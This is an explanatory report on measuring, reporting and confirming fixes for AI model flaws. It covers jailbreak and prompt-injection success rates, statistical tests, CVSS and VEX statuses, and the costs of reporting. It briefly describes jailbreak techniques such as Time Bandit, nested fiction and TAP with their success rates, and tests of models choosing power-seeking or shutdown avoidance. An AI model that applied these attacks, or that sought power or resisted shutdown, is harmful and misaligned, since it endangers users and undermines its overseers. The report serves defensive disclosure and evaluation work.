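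The last column below shows what would happen if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. The tests used different attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
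| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its pre-release testing of the model.

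### Why can the independence assumption fail?

In every row of the table, success rose more slowly than it would have if attempts were independent. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in half the situations and never in the other half, so the average for one attempt is 5%. If every situation had a 5% rate, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed, but here that would happen in only about half the situations.

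Anthropic's more detailed results show this clustering. The company tested Opus 5 in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

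Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, provided the tested scenarios are as common in real use as in the test, but it does change who gets hurt. If the vulnerable scenario were an everyday task such as reading email, the 0.54% average would badly understate the danger to the people who do it, whereas for an unusual task it would overstate the danger to nearly everyone.

Clean results are also less reassuring when attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's browser tests, Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards resisted all 1,290 attempts, 10 in each of 129 environments. If the attempts were independent, the zero-failure bound would be about 0.2%. If the 10 attempts in each environment always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 129 observations, and the bound would be about 2.3%. The correct bound is probably between the two.

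Failures can also cluster in time. A faulty server update may affect thousands of users in an hour and none the next day. Within one long conversation, a mistake can make further mistakes more likely, because the model continues from text that already contains the first one.

#### Attackers who learn

An attacker may also change the attack after each failure, so the success rate can rise from one attempt to the next. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested them on tasks that hadn't been used to develop them. Against this model, the best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. A low success rate for a known attack may therefore mean only that nobody has adapted it yet.

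An attack found in one product may also work on others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If a reporter finds an attack that rarely works on a robust model, the people exposed may therefore include users of less robust models, where it could work more often.

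### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer that can test only a thousand requests may need to know whether a failure will appear among millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

The method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that one particular prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that draws a refusal on every ordinary test may still have a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of producing it. If the tests record only zero failures, the information in that difference is lost.

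#### The extrapolation step

The developer estimates the elicitation probability for each prompt in the test set, then uses only the ten highest estimates, which come from the tail of the distribution. The method assumes that each time the number of prompts grows by the same factor, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so the value has shrunk to 75% of what it was. If this continues:

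| Riskiest prompt among | Negative logarithm | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. They fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each score is, extend the line, and convert the result back into a probability. The assumption that the relationship is a straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the size of rare floods.

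The developer can then forecast three things:

- how likely the single riskiest prompt is to cause a failure;
- what share of prompts will exceed a chosen probability, such as 50%;
- how likely at least one failure is if users send each of n prompts once.

The third is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the prompts, where each prompt has its own failure rate p. It can be high even when no single prompt fails often, because many small probabilities add up.

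#### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these questions and checked them against results from much larger samples. To save time, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of generating answers thousands of times.

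When they used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and four models, the figure was 72%. The comparison method assumed that the scores of all the prompts followed a bell curve, and did worse:

| What they forecast | Average error of the tail method | Average error of the bell-curve method |
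|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest question | About 50-fold | About 250-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 questions | About 20-fold | About 300-fold |
| Share of questions above a chosen probability | About 6- to 7-fold | About 2,000- to 11,000-fold |

The method is usually within a factor of ten, but its average error is 50-fold because some forecasts missed by far more than that. The misses on the riskiest question were still small in absolute terms, averaging under 2 percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. For safety, overestimating is usually better than underestimating, and the tail method underestimated the riskiest question 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

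A smaller test was closer to what a flaw reporter would do. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a key harmful term. The forecasts for the riskiest question were off by about 17 percentage points on average. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether that question's probability of producing the term would exceed 50%.

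The method also worked reasonably well without an attacker. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On average, the method's estimate for the riskiest system prompt was off by 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no tested system prompt had made the bad choice more likely than the good one. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also not match what a model does when it acts freely.

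#### When does the method break?

The forecast is based on ten prompts, so it can change considerably with another random sample. A small sample may also miss the real tail entirely. If one rare phrase triggers a failure every time and none of the tested prompts resembles it, the top ten will not reveal the failure.

The test prompts must also resemble the ones people will send later. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the prompts differ, and attackers change theirs on purpose. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue, but nobody has shown that it does.

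An outside reporter would struggle to use the method on a closed model. Calculating the probability of a specific answer requires token probabilities, which many APIs don't return. The reporter could sample repeatedly instead, but running 1,000 prompts 100 times each takes 100,000 requests, plus a judge accurate enough to label the rare failures. Submitting the count for each prompt and leaving the forecast to the developer is more practical, because the developer can run the model cheaply and has a record of real prompts.

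### What does a CVSS score measure?

CVSS, the severity score for software vulnerabilities, runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, the scorer answers four questions about how the attack works: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. The scorer then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability. Each answer has a fixed number. For a flaw that stays within one security boundary:

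impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × network access × complexity × privileges × user action

If the impact is zero, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

One example is a hidden instruction that makes an agent send a user's private email to an attacker. The attack works over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77), needs no privileges (0.85) and requires the user to ask the agent to read something (0.62). It causes a high loss of confidentiality (0.56) and no other loss. The impact is 3.60 and the exploitability is 2.84, so the score is 6.5, or "medium".

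| Flaw | Complexity | User must act | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that leaks private email | Low | Yes | High, confidentiality | 6.5 |
| The same injection, but unreliable | High | Yes | High, confidentiality | 5.3 |
| Chatbot writes a bank-fraud email on request | Low | No | None to the system | 0 |
| The same email, counted as a small loss of integrity | Low | No | Low, integrity | 5.3 |

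Unreliability affects this calculation only through the complexity question, which has two possible answers. Low complexity means an attacker can expect repeatable success. An injection that works 60% of the time would probably qualify as low complexity, and one that works 0.2% of the time probably wouldn't. Their success rates differ 300-fold, but their scores would differ by only 1.2 points. Version 4.0, published in 2023, has a separate question that covers attacks needing several attempts, but that question also has only two answers.

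The bank-fraud email fits the scoring even worse. The system leaks nothing, loses no data and keeps running, so a strict scorer would give the flaw a 0. Another scorer might call the forbidden output a small loss of integrity and give it 5.3, the same score as an unreliable attack that exposes someone's private email. Neither score measures the effect on the person who receives the fraudulent email.

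The base score also doesn't account for exposure, so a flaw gets the same score in a product with 100 users as in one with a billion. Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but no part of it uses a measured success rate or the number of affected users. The score fits accidental failures worst, because half the calculation describes an attacker and these failures don't involve one.

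FLARE-AI can convert its reports into CVSS fields, but Longpre and colleagues describe this for traditional security problems, which for them include prompt injection and model extraction. That limit is sensible, because reporters of other flaws would do better to describe the rate, exposure and harm separately than to force them into one score.

### Harm to individuals and to society

An early version of FLARE-AI had a single severity rating. Academic researchers who reviewed it objected that some flaws look minor in one conversation but become severe at scale. Their examples were subtle misinformation and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Longpre and colleagues replaced the single rating with two, one for harm to individuals and one for harm to society.

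Suppose Example Chat tells one user that a weak business plan is brilliant. The user might waste a weekend on it, so the individual rating would be low. If it tells a million people the same thing, some will borrow money they can't repay. Part of the harm to society is the sum of these losses, but a shared error can also do damage that isn't visible in any individual case. If a chatbot slightly misstates the same fact about an election to millions of voters, each voter loses very little, but the error pushes all of them in the same direction and could affect the result.

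Conversely, a flaw that exposes one person's address to a violent former partner could be catastrophic for that person but have almost no effect on society. A developer that used only the societal rating might give it the lowest priority.

The two ratings help, but they don't replace an estimate of exposure. A reporter who chooses "high" for society is guessing how many people the flaw reaches, and the recipient needs to see that guess to check it. FLARE-AI's printed sample report also shows only one severity label, "high", though the raw data it omits may include the separate ratings.

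#### Who is affected?

Reporters use the FLARE-AI form to identify which groups a flaw affects. Researchers found some of its original choices too vague, including "administrators", "vulnerable populations" and "developers". They wanted the form to distinguish people who build AI models from people who build software with those models. In the final version, reporters can choose from a list and then specify in their own words who is affected.

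The free text is the more useful part for a rare flaw. An entry such as "people who ask about medicine doses in Welsh" is much more useful to a developer than "users", because it identifies a group whose requests the developer can count and test. It could also show that a flaw with a tiny overall rate is common for a small group. If one conversation in 100,000 is in Welsh and about medicine doses, and the product gets half of those wrong, the overall rate is 1 in 200,000, but the rate for those users is 50%.

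### What can an outside reporter know about prevalence?

A reporter can measure how often a flaw appears in their own tests, but usually not in real use. Chouldechova and colleagues' point that a success rate depends on the test's goals and conditions applies here too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly explains that the percentages from OpenAI's tests measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

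Even which model looks safer can depend on the test. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. In Anthropic's tests, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. Differences in the attacks, the number of attempts or the versions tested could explain the reversal. A reporter who saw only one set of results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model's users were in more danger.

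The developer usually knows more, but not everything:

| Quantity | What the reporter can establish | What the developer may be able to add |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per trial | The count for each tested prompt, in the tested configuration | Many more trials, including with different filters or settings |
| Exposure | What a user has to do to encounter the flaw, and whether other people have reported it publicly | How many users send similar requests, if logs and privacy rules allow a search |
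| Retries | Whether an attacker can repeat the attempt, and at what cost | Whether monitoring would detect or block repeated attempts |
| Harm per failure | The harm seen in the tests, and who could plausibly suffer it | Complaints, refunds or incidents linked to similar outputs |

The full exposure for a downloadable model may be unknown, because its developer can't see how people use the copies. A company that has built the model into its own product may have the relevant logs.

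An accurate answer from the Example Chat reporter to a question about prevalence would be "8 failures in 20 runs of one prompt; number of users sending similar requests unknown". The reporter can add that the prompt was a plain request in English, needed no technical skill and worked on a free account. These details help the developer estimate who might send it, and are more informative than choosing "uncommon" from a list. If a form allows only one word, the reporter should put the counts in the description.

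## Does a report still hold when the model or deployment changes?

A flaw report describes one configuration on one date. If Example Chat's developer replaced its model a week after receiving the bank-fraud report, the 8 failures in 20 runs would still be good evidence about the old model, but they would show little about the new one. Someone would have to test again, and the right test depends on the claim:

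- A persistence claim is that a later snapshot still has the flaw. It needs fresh trials on that snapshot, with the same settings, access route and judge as before.
- A configuration claim is that the same snapshot also fails in another setup, such as through the API or with web search on. The tester should change one part at a time, or they won't know which part made the difference.
- A transfer claim is that another developer's model fails too. It needs fresh trials on that model, and the report should state whether the tester adapted the prompt to it.

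CERT/CC's public warning *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) shows why configuration matters. It describes a jailbreak called Time Bandit, in which the user sets a conversation in a historical period and gradually moves to forbidden subjects. The jailbreak could start with direct prompts, which didn't need a login, or through ChatGPT's search function, which required one. A fix for only one route would have left the other open. CERT/CC replicated the jailbreak several times in a row, but the warning gives no success rate for either route.

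Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target model, from transfer attacks, developed on a different one. Suppose a reporter spends a day refining a prompt on Example Chat until it works 40% of the time, then tries it on a rival, where it works 5% of the time. A day's work on the rival might have produced a much better prompt, so the 5% doesn't show that the rival is safer.

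### How many clean runs confirm a fix?

Suppose a prompt failed 30% of the time before an update, and the developer now runs it 20 times without a failure. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of this would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000. If the old rate was only 5%, 20 clean runs would be almost no evidence of a fix.

| Old failure rate | Chance of 20 clean runs if nothing changed | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
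|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The old rate is an estimate. If the 30% came from 6 failures in 20 runs, the true rate could have been as low as 15%. At that rate, 20 clean runs would happen by luck about 4% of the time, which is barely enough evidence for the developer to conclude that the rate had fallen.

Clean runs also can't show that the rate has reached zero. After 59 of them, it could still be nearly 5%. Nguyen and colleagues got unsafe answers from models by repeating requests the models had first refused. They suggest that safety training may produce "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". If so, developers should expect a small rate to remain after many fixes.

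#### Comparing the rates before and after

When some failures remain after an update, the developer has to compare two uncertain rates. Suppose the Example Chat prompt failed in 8 of 20 runs before the update and in 3 of 20 after it. The observed rate fell by 25 points, from 40% to 15%, but the 95% interval for the change, calculated from the two Wilson intervals with Newcombe's method, runs from a fall of 48 points to a rise of 3, so the update may have had no effect. With 40 failures in 100 runs before and 15 in 100 after, the interval is a fall of 13 to 36 points, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

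The developer needs about 80 trials on each snapshot to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 40% to 20%, and about 355 on each for a fall from 40% to 30%. If the reporter measured the 40% in only 20 trials and the old snapshot is no longer available, no number of new trials could confirm a fall to 25%, because the old snapshot's true rate might have been only 22%.

Even large samples can't show that the model caused a difference if something else also changed between the two tests. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. One method was to rewrite each request once in a more persuasive form, such as a question from a researcher. It succeeded 33 times against Claude Fable 5 and 597 times against its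 successor, Fable 5.1. The success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, and the interval for the increase is roughly 6.6 to 7.8 points, so luck can't explain it.

But Franco also used a different model to write the persuasive prompts in the second round, and a better attacker would raise the rate even if the target were no weaker. Franco therefore defends the direction of the change but not its exact size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the change came from the attacker.

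### Why should a fix face new variants of the prompt?

A reported prompt can stop working while the flaw remains. The developer might train the model on that prompt, or block a distinctive phrase in it, and a paraphrase might still work. An unrelated update can also break a fragile prompt.

In Franco's tests, new wording succeeded far more often than old wording. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or placing it in a well-known role-play script, succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. TAP, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompts after seeing the target's responses, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, respectively. A tester who used only the fixed disguises would have concluded that these models almost never fail.

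The developer should therefore test a fix on new prompts that ask for the same kind of thing, and run them on both the old and the new snapshot. Suppose there are 100 such prompts, each run once per snapshot:

| | Fails on new snapshot | Acceptable on new snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on old snapshot | 10 | 25 |
| Acceptable on old snapshot | 5 | 60 |

The failure rate fell from 35% to 15%. Only the 30 prompts whose result changed help show whether the fall is real. If the update had made no difference, about half of them would have gone from failing to passing and half the other way. A split at least as uneven as the observed 25 to 5 would then occur only about once in 3,000 times. This is McNemar's test, and it is often more sensitive than comparing two separate sets of prompts, because the same easy and hard prompts are used before and after the update.

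The reporter can help by holding back some variants until the developer believes the fix is ready, so the developer can't have trained the model on them.

### Do old jailbreaks work on newer models?

When the model changes, some published jailbreaks still work almost every time, while others stop working completely. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from their papers, and from the original code where it was available. They first tested each one on a model from its original paper, and the success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average. Then they ran all 30 on ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge for each.

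| Jailbreak | Published rate | Rebuilt version, same model | Rebuilt version on GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 42% on GPT-4 | 42% | 0% |
| AIM | 94% on GPT-4 | 88% | 0% |
| TAP | 94% on GPT-4o | 86% | 0% |
| AIR | 95% on GPT-4o | 100% | 78% |
| JAIL-CON-CVT | 79% on GPT-4o | 78% | 90% |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | 92% on GPT-4o | 91% | 94% |

The last column uses different requests or judges from the earlier ones for some attacks, so small differences mean little, but large ones are more informative. Rerunning only TAP would have suggested that OpenAI had solved the problem by GPT-5.1, while rerunning only JAIL-CON-CIT would have suggested that nothing had changed. The average for all 30 attacks was 29.5%, which doesn't reflect either result.

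Even the zero for TAP isn't conclusive, because TAP is a search method rather than a fixed prompt, and its results depend partly on the attacker model that runs it. In Franco's tests, TAP worked on 5% to 9% of requests to three recent Claude models, although those tests used different target models and a different set of requests.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer releases, most clearly within one model family. They also found that jailbreaks had low success rates on some smaller models because those models couldn't follow the complicated instructions and produced incoherent or irrelevant text. A more capable successor might follow those instructions, so a jailbreak that fails today could work after an upgrade.

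Some methods also scored far lower than originally reported, partly because Huang and colleagues used a stricter criterion. They required a complete answer to the original harmful question, whereas some attacks rewrite the question so heavily that the model answers a different one. If a developer uses a stricter judge than the reporter did, a flaw can seem to have faded even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

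#### Failed reruns

A rerun can also fail because the tester rebuilt the attack badly. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack, using the code raised the rate by 48.6 percentage points. Another attack stayed 16 points below its published rate even though its main logic matched the original. Fang and colleagues suspect that small details, such as message formatting and the output length limit, caused the gap.

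Before deciding that a flaw is gone, a developer should run its version of the attack on the original model snapshot. If the attack fails there too, the developer probably reproduced it incorrectly. Reporters can prevent many such errors by attaching the script they used, or the complete messages if they worked by hand.

Rebuilding an attack took the agents 28 minutes on average, so developers could reasonably keep old reports as regression tests and rerun them on every release to check that old problems haven't returned.

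#### Did the model change, or the system around it?

A different success rate doesn't show which part of the system changed. In the tests that Franco ran on all three models, Fable 5 returned text for 56% of attempts and Fable 5.1 for 76%. The rest were empty responses, which could never count as model failures. TAP succeeded on 5.0% of all requests to Fable 5 and 8.8% of those to Fable 5.1, but the rates were closer among attempts that got a response, at 9.7% and 12.1%.

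Much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came from answering less often. If a filter caused the empty responses, the model itself might be nearly as easy to break, and the flaw could return in any product that uses the model without the filter. A developer that addresses a flaw with a filter has evidence of a fix only for configurations that include the filter.

### What if nobody outside can reach the old version?

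Anyone who keeps a copy of a downloadable model can show years later that a reported flaw was real. A new release doesn't repair the old copies, which people may go on using. With a hosted model, however, users can no longer reproduce the flaw once the developer has changed the system, as Cattell and colleagues point out.

Suppose Example Chat's developer updates the model on Tuesday and opens the bank-fraud report on Wednesday. Its staff run the prompt 50 times, see no failures and reply that they can't reproduce the flaw. They may be honest, but the reporter can't prove that the flaw existed before the update, and nobody outside the company can measure whether the update helped. The same problem arises when a developer retires a dated snapshot, or when a provider redirects requests for it to a newer model.

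Timestamped logs are the simplest protection, because the developer can match them with its own records. The reporter should ask the developer straight away to preserve those records, before their retention period ends. Logs can't provide new trials, though, so a reporter who ran the prompt only three times will never have a good estimate of how often the old version showed the flaw.

A developer could keep retired model snapshots and rerun the report's trials on them, which would supply the missing half of a before-and-after comparison. The developer would also need to archive the system prompt, filters and tools, and some conditions would be hard to recreate, such as what a web search returned that day. Outsiders would have to trust the result, so the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues propose for disputes could supervise the rerun.

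Cattell and colleagues also propose automating the verification of reports. A system that ran each prompt 50 times as soon as a report arrived would record a baseline before anyone had time to change the model. This would take fewer resources than a later replay, at least for flaws that an automatic judge can recognise.

Whatever the developer does, a public record can state when somebody last saw the failure. For Example Chat, it might read "last confirmed 2 December 2026, 8 failures in 20 runs, snapshot unknown". If a later test finds nothing, the record should keep the original line and include the new result with its date. Readers can then see that the flaw was real, how old the evidence is and whether anyone has checked since.

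### When should a reporter notify several developers?

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The reporter, or a coordinator such as CERT, usually has to tell the other developers. Software can send one report to many recipients, but someone still has to decide who has a reason to receive it.

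One logged failure on a developer's product is enough to notify that developer privately, because the reporter is only claiming that the failure is possible. The reporter should have some reason to expect the flaw in a product they haven't tested before notifying its developer. For example, the product might use the same underlying model as an affected product, or the attack might have worked on several unrelated models.

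That expectation can be badly wrong. In tests by Fang and colleagues, JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B and on none to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The notice should therefore state that the product is untested and include the prompts so that its developer can check. If a private warning proves unnecessary, the recipient has only had to run a short test, but a public claim that the product is affected needs a failure on that product.

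CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a case with unusually good grounds for notifying many companies, because each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on every product listed for it. In the first, which worked on eight products, the user asks the model to imagine one fictional scenario inside another. In the second, which worked on seven, the user asks how the model should not reply to a request. CERT/CC notified seven companies in March and April 2025 and published the note on 25 April.

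The note is much less clear about who was affected:

- The text names eight products as affected by the first jailbreak, but the company list marks six of its seven companies "Unknown".
- The seventh, DeepSeek, has the status "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, although the text names it as affected. Its statement doesn't deny that the jailbreak worked. It calls the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability.
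- Microsoft's Copilot appears in the text, but Microsoft isn't in the company list.

The machine-readable version is worse because it omits the six "unknown" statuses. According to CERT/CC, the format of its notes supports only "known affected" and "known not affected". The only status left in the file is DeepSeek's "known not affected", so a program that read only the statuses would find one unaffected company and no affected ones.

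#### Listing the systems

A report can avoid this confusion by giving a result for each system, separate from the developer's response. The table below adds other invented products to the Example Chat report.

| System | Failures | Entry | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example Chat, website | 8 in 20 | Affected | 2 December 2026 |
| Example 4, API | 0 in 20 | Not observed; rate could be up to 14% | 3 December 2026 |
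| Second Chat, website | 5 in 20 | Affected | 3 December 2026 |
| Third Chat, website | 0 in 100 | Not observed; rate could be up to 3% | 4 December 2026 |
| Fourth Chat, built on Example 4 | None run | Untested; same underlying model | — |
| Bank Helper, gives only prewritten answers | None run | Unaffected; can't write new text | — |

The report should call only the last product "unaffected", because only that product has a known reason why the failure can't happen. The API result is a configuration claim about Example 4, and the results for Second Chat and Third Chat are transfer claims. So the report should also say that the reporter used the same prompt on all of them.

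### Can a flaw be "fixed" if its rate doesn't reach zero?

Software companies already publish machine-readable statements about which products have a vulnerability. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) sets out four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. OASIS, a standards body, adds "unknown" in version 2.1 of CSAF, its format for security advisories. "Unknown" means that nobody knows whether a version is affected and nobody is investigating.

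| Status | Meaning for software | Difficulty with an AI flaw that varies | Clearer entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | The version has the vulnerability | A 40% rate and a 0.1% rate get the same label | Affected, with the count |
| Not affected | The version doesn't have it, for a stated reason | Twenty refusals aren't a reason | Not observed in 20 trials |
| Fixed | The version contains a fix | Readers will assume the rate is zero | Reduced, with the counts before and after |
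| Under investigation | Someone is finding out | None | The same |
| Unknown | Nobody is finding out | It may hide whether anyone ran a test | Untested, or tested without a clear result |

VEX also has no default status, so a product's absence from the list doesn't mean that it is safe or that it is affected. This rule suits AI flaws well. VEX's accepted reasons for "not affected" also apply to AI flaws in some cases. One accepted reason is that the vulnerable component isn't present. For example, a hidden instruction to send email can't succeed in a chatbot that has no access to email.

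The label "fixed" is the hardest to carry over. In CSAF, a reader should assume a vendor's official fix fully resolves the vulnerability unless otherwise noted in the advisory. A fixed product should have a severity score of 0 or no score. A mitigation reduces the risk without resolving the vulnerability, and the format doesn't allow it alongside "fixed".

Suppose an update cuts the bank-fraud rate from 40% to 2%. If people send the prompt 100,000 times, the product will still write about 2,000 fraudulent emails, so "fixed" would be misleading, while "Affected" with a mitigation is accurate. But an update that cut the rate only to 35% would get the same entry, so readers couldn't tell a large improvement from a small one. The Time Bandit note has a related problem, because it says OpenAI has mitigated the jailbreak but still lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no test after the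 mitigation.

Version ranges can also mislead, because a newer model may resist some attacks better and others worse. CSAF lets a company name the last affected version, which implies that later ones contain a fix. Franco found that from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the persuasion method became much more successful overall. The status of an AI flaw should therefore cover only the snapshots that somebody has tested.

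Existing formats can hold most of this information as free text. VEX has optional status notes that can explain how someone determined the status. After the update, Example Chat's developer could keep the status "affected" and write "reported prompt: 40 failures in 100 runs before, 2 in 100 after; new variants: 35 in 100 before, 15 in 100 after". The note also needs the date of the last test, because VEX's timestamp only records when someone last edited the statement.

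## How much evidence can reporters be asked to supply?

A recipient can reasonably ask for anything that only the reporter knows, such as the conversation in which the failure appeared. There is less reason to ask for repeated trials, because the developer can run them too, usually at less cost.

Security researchers and recipients of flaw reports disagreed about how much detail to require when Longpre and colleagues consulted them on FLARE-AI. The security researchers worried that a long form with many required fields would discourage reporting. Recipients wanted more detail so they could tell which reports were valid and urgent and which team should handle them. The security researchers' worry is plausible, but the consultation didn't measure how much a longer form would reduce reporting.

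### The case for each side

Suppose a man has discussed his medicines with Example Chat for several weeks, with memory on, and it then gives him a dose that his pharmacist says is dangerous. He can copy the conversation, but he can't rerun it, because a new chat would start from a different memory. He has never heard of a snapshot or a sampling setting. If the report form required 20 trials, he would probably close it, and the developer would never learn about the dose.

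Rerunning might not help the reporter. If a failure appears once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 more. Requiring reporters to reproduce a failure would therefore exclude many of the rare failures that do the most harm at scale.

The recipients also have good reason to ask for more detail, because two more minutes of the man's time could save an engineer a day. If he writes only "it gave me dangerous medical advice", the developer can't tell whether his complaint matches 50 others or describes something new. Someone has to write back to him, which is impossible if he reported anonymously, and the logs may expire or the model may change in the meantime.

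As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only a few fields. The form highlights useful optional ones and explains why contact details help. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will still have to follow up.

This design is sensible, but it leaves the steps to reproduce and the session identifier optional. For a flaw in a model's outputs, it would be better to require either the conversation or permission to read it, and to accept "unknown" for almost everything else.

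### What do 100 trials cost?

For a chat prompt, 100 trials cost a few dollars. For a long agent task, they can cost thousands. The estimates below use list prices per million tokens:

- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $8 for input and $40 for output.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives $10 and $50.
- A price table from OpenAI gives $2 and $10 for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol.

| 100 runs of | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
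|---|---|---|---|
| A chat prompt | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| A 50-step agent task | $150 | $600 | $750 |
| A 200-step agent task | $2,120 | $8,480 | $10,600 |

The chat row assumes a 300-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. If the model also produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the Fable 5.2 figure would rise to about $24. The 50-step row assumes 12,000 tokens of input and 600 of output per step, the typical load given in modelcompare.dev's price comparison page, *Claude Fable 5*. The last row assumes 50,000 tokens of input per step, because an agent rereads its growing history each time it acts.

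Discounts can reduce these costs considerably. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed and stored. If 95% of the input qualified for this rate, 100 runs of the 200-step task on Fable 5.2 would cost roughly $1,100. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests sent in batches. This suits chat prompts but is less useful for agents, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

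Reporters may be limited more by time than by money. The Example Chat reporter spent 75 minutes on 20 conversations, so 100 would take more than six hours. A script could send the same prompt through the API 100 times in minutes, but the results would apply to the API and not the website. Someone then has to label the 100 outputs, which takes another hour and 40 minutes at a minute each.

At ten seconds per step, 100 runs of the 200-step task would take about 56 hours one after another. The tester would also have to restore the files and accounts after every run and read 100 long logs. Requiring 100 trials is reasonable for a professional testing a chat prompt, but it would stop most outsiders from reporting a flaw in a long agent task. For long agent tasks, the recipient should accept a few complete logs and run the remaining trials itself.

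#### Rate limits, bans and other people's accounts

Provider restrictions can stop some reporters from running the trials even when they can afford them. Providers limit how many requests an account can send in a given period, and sending a forbidden request 100 times looks much like abuse. The reporter could lose the account, along with the conversations that prove the flaw.

A developer that wants many trials should offer approved testers accounts with higher limits. Getting around the limits isn't a good alternative. OpenAI's safety bounty lists bypassing anti-automation controls and evading account bans as reportable problems themselves.

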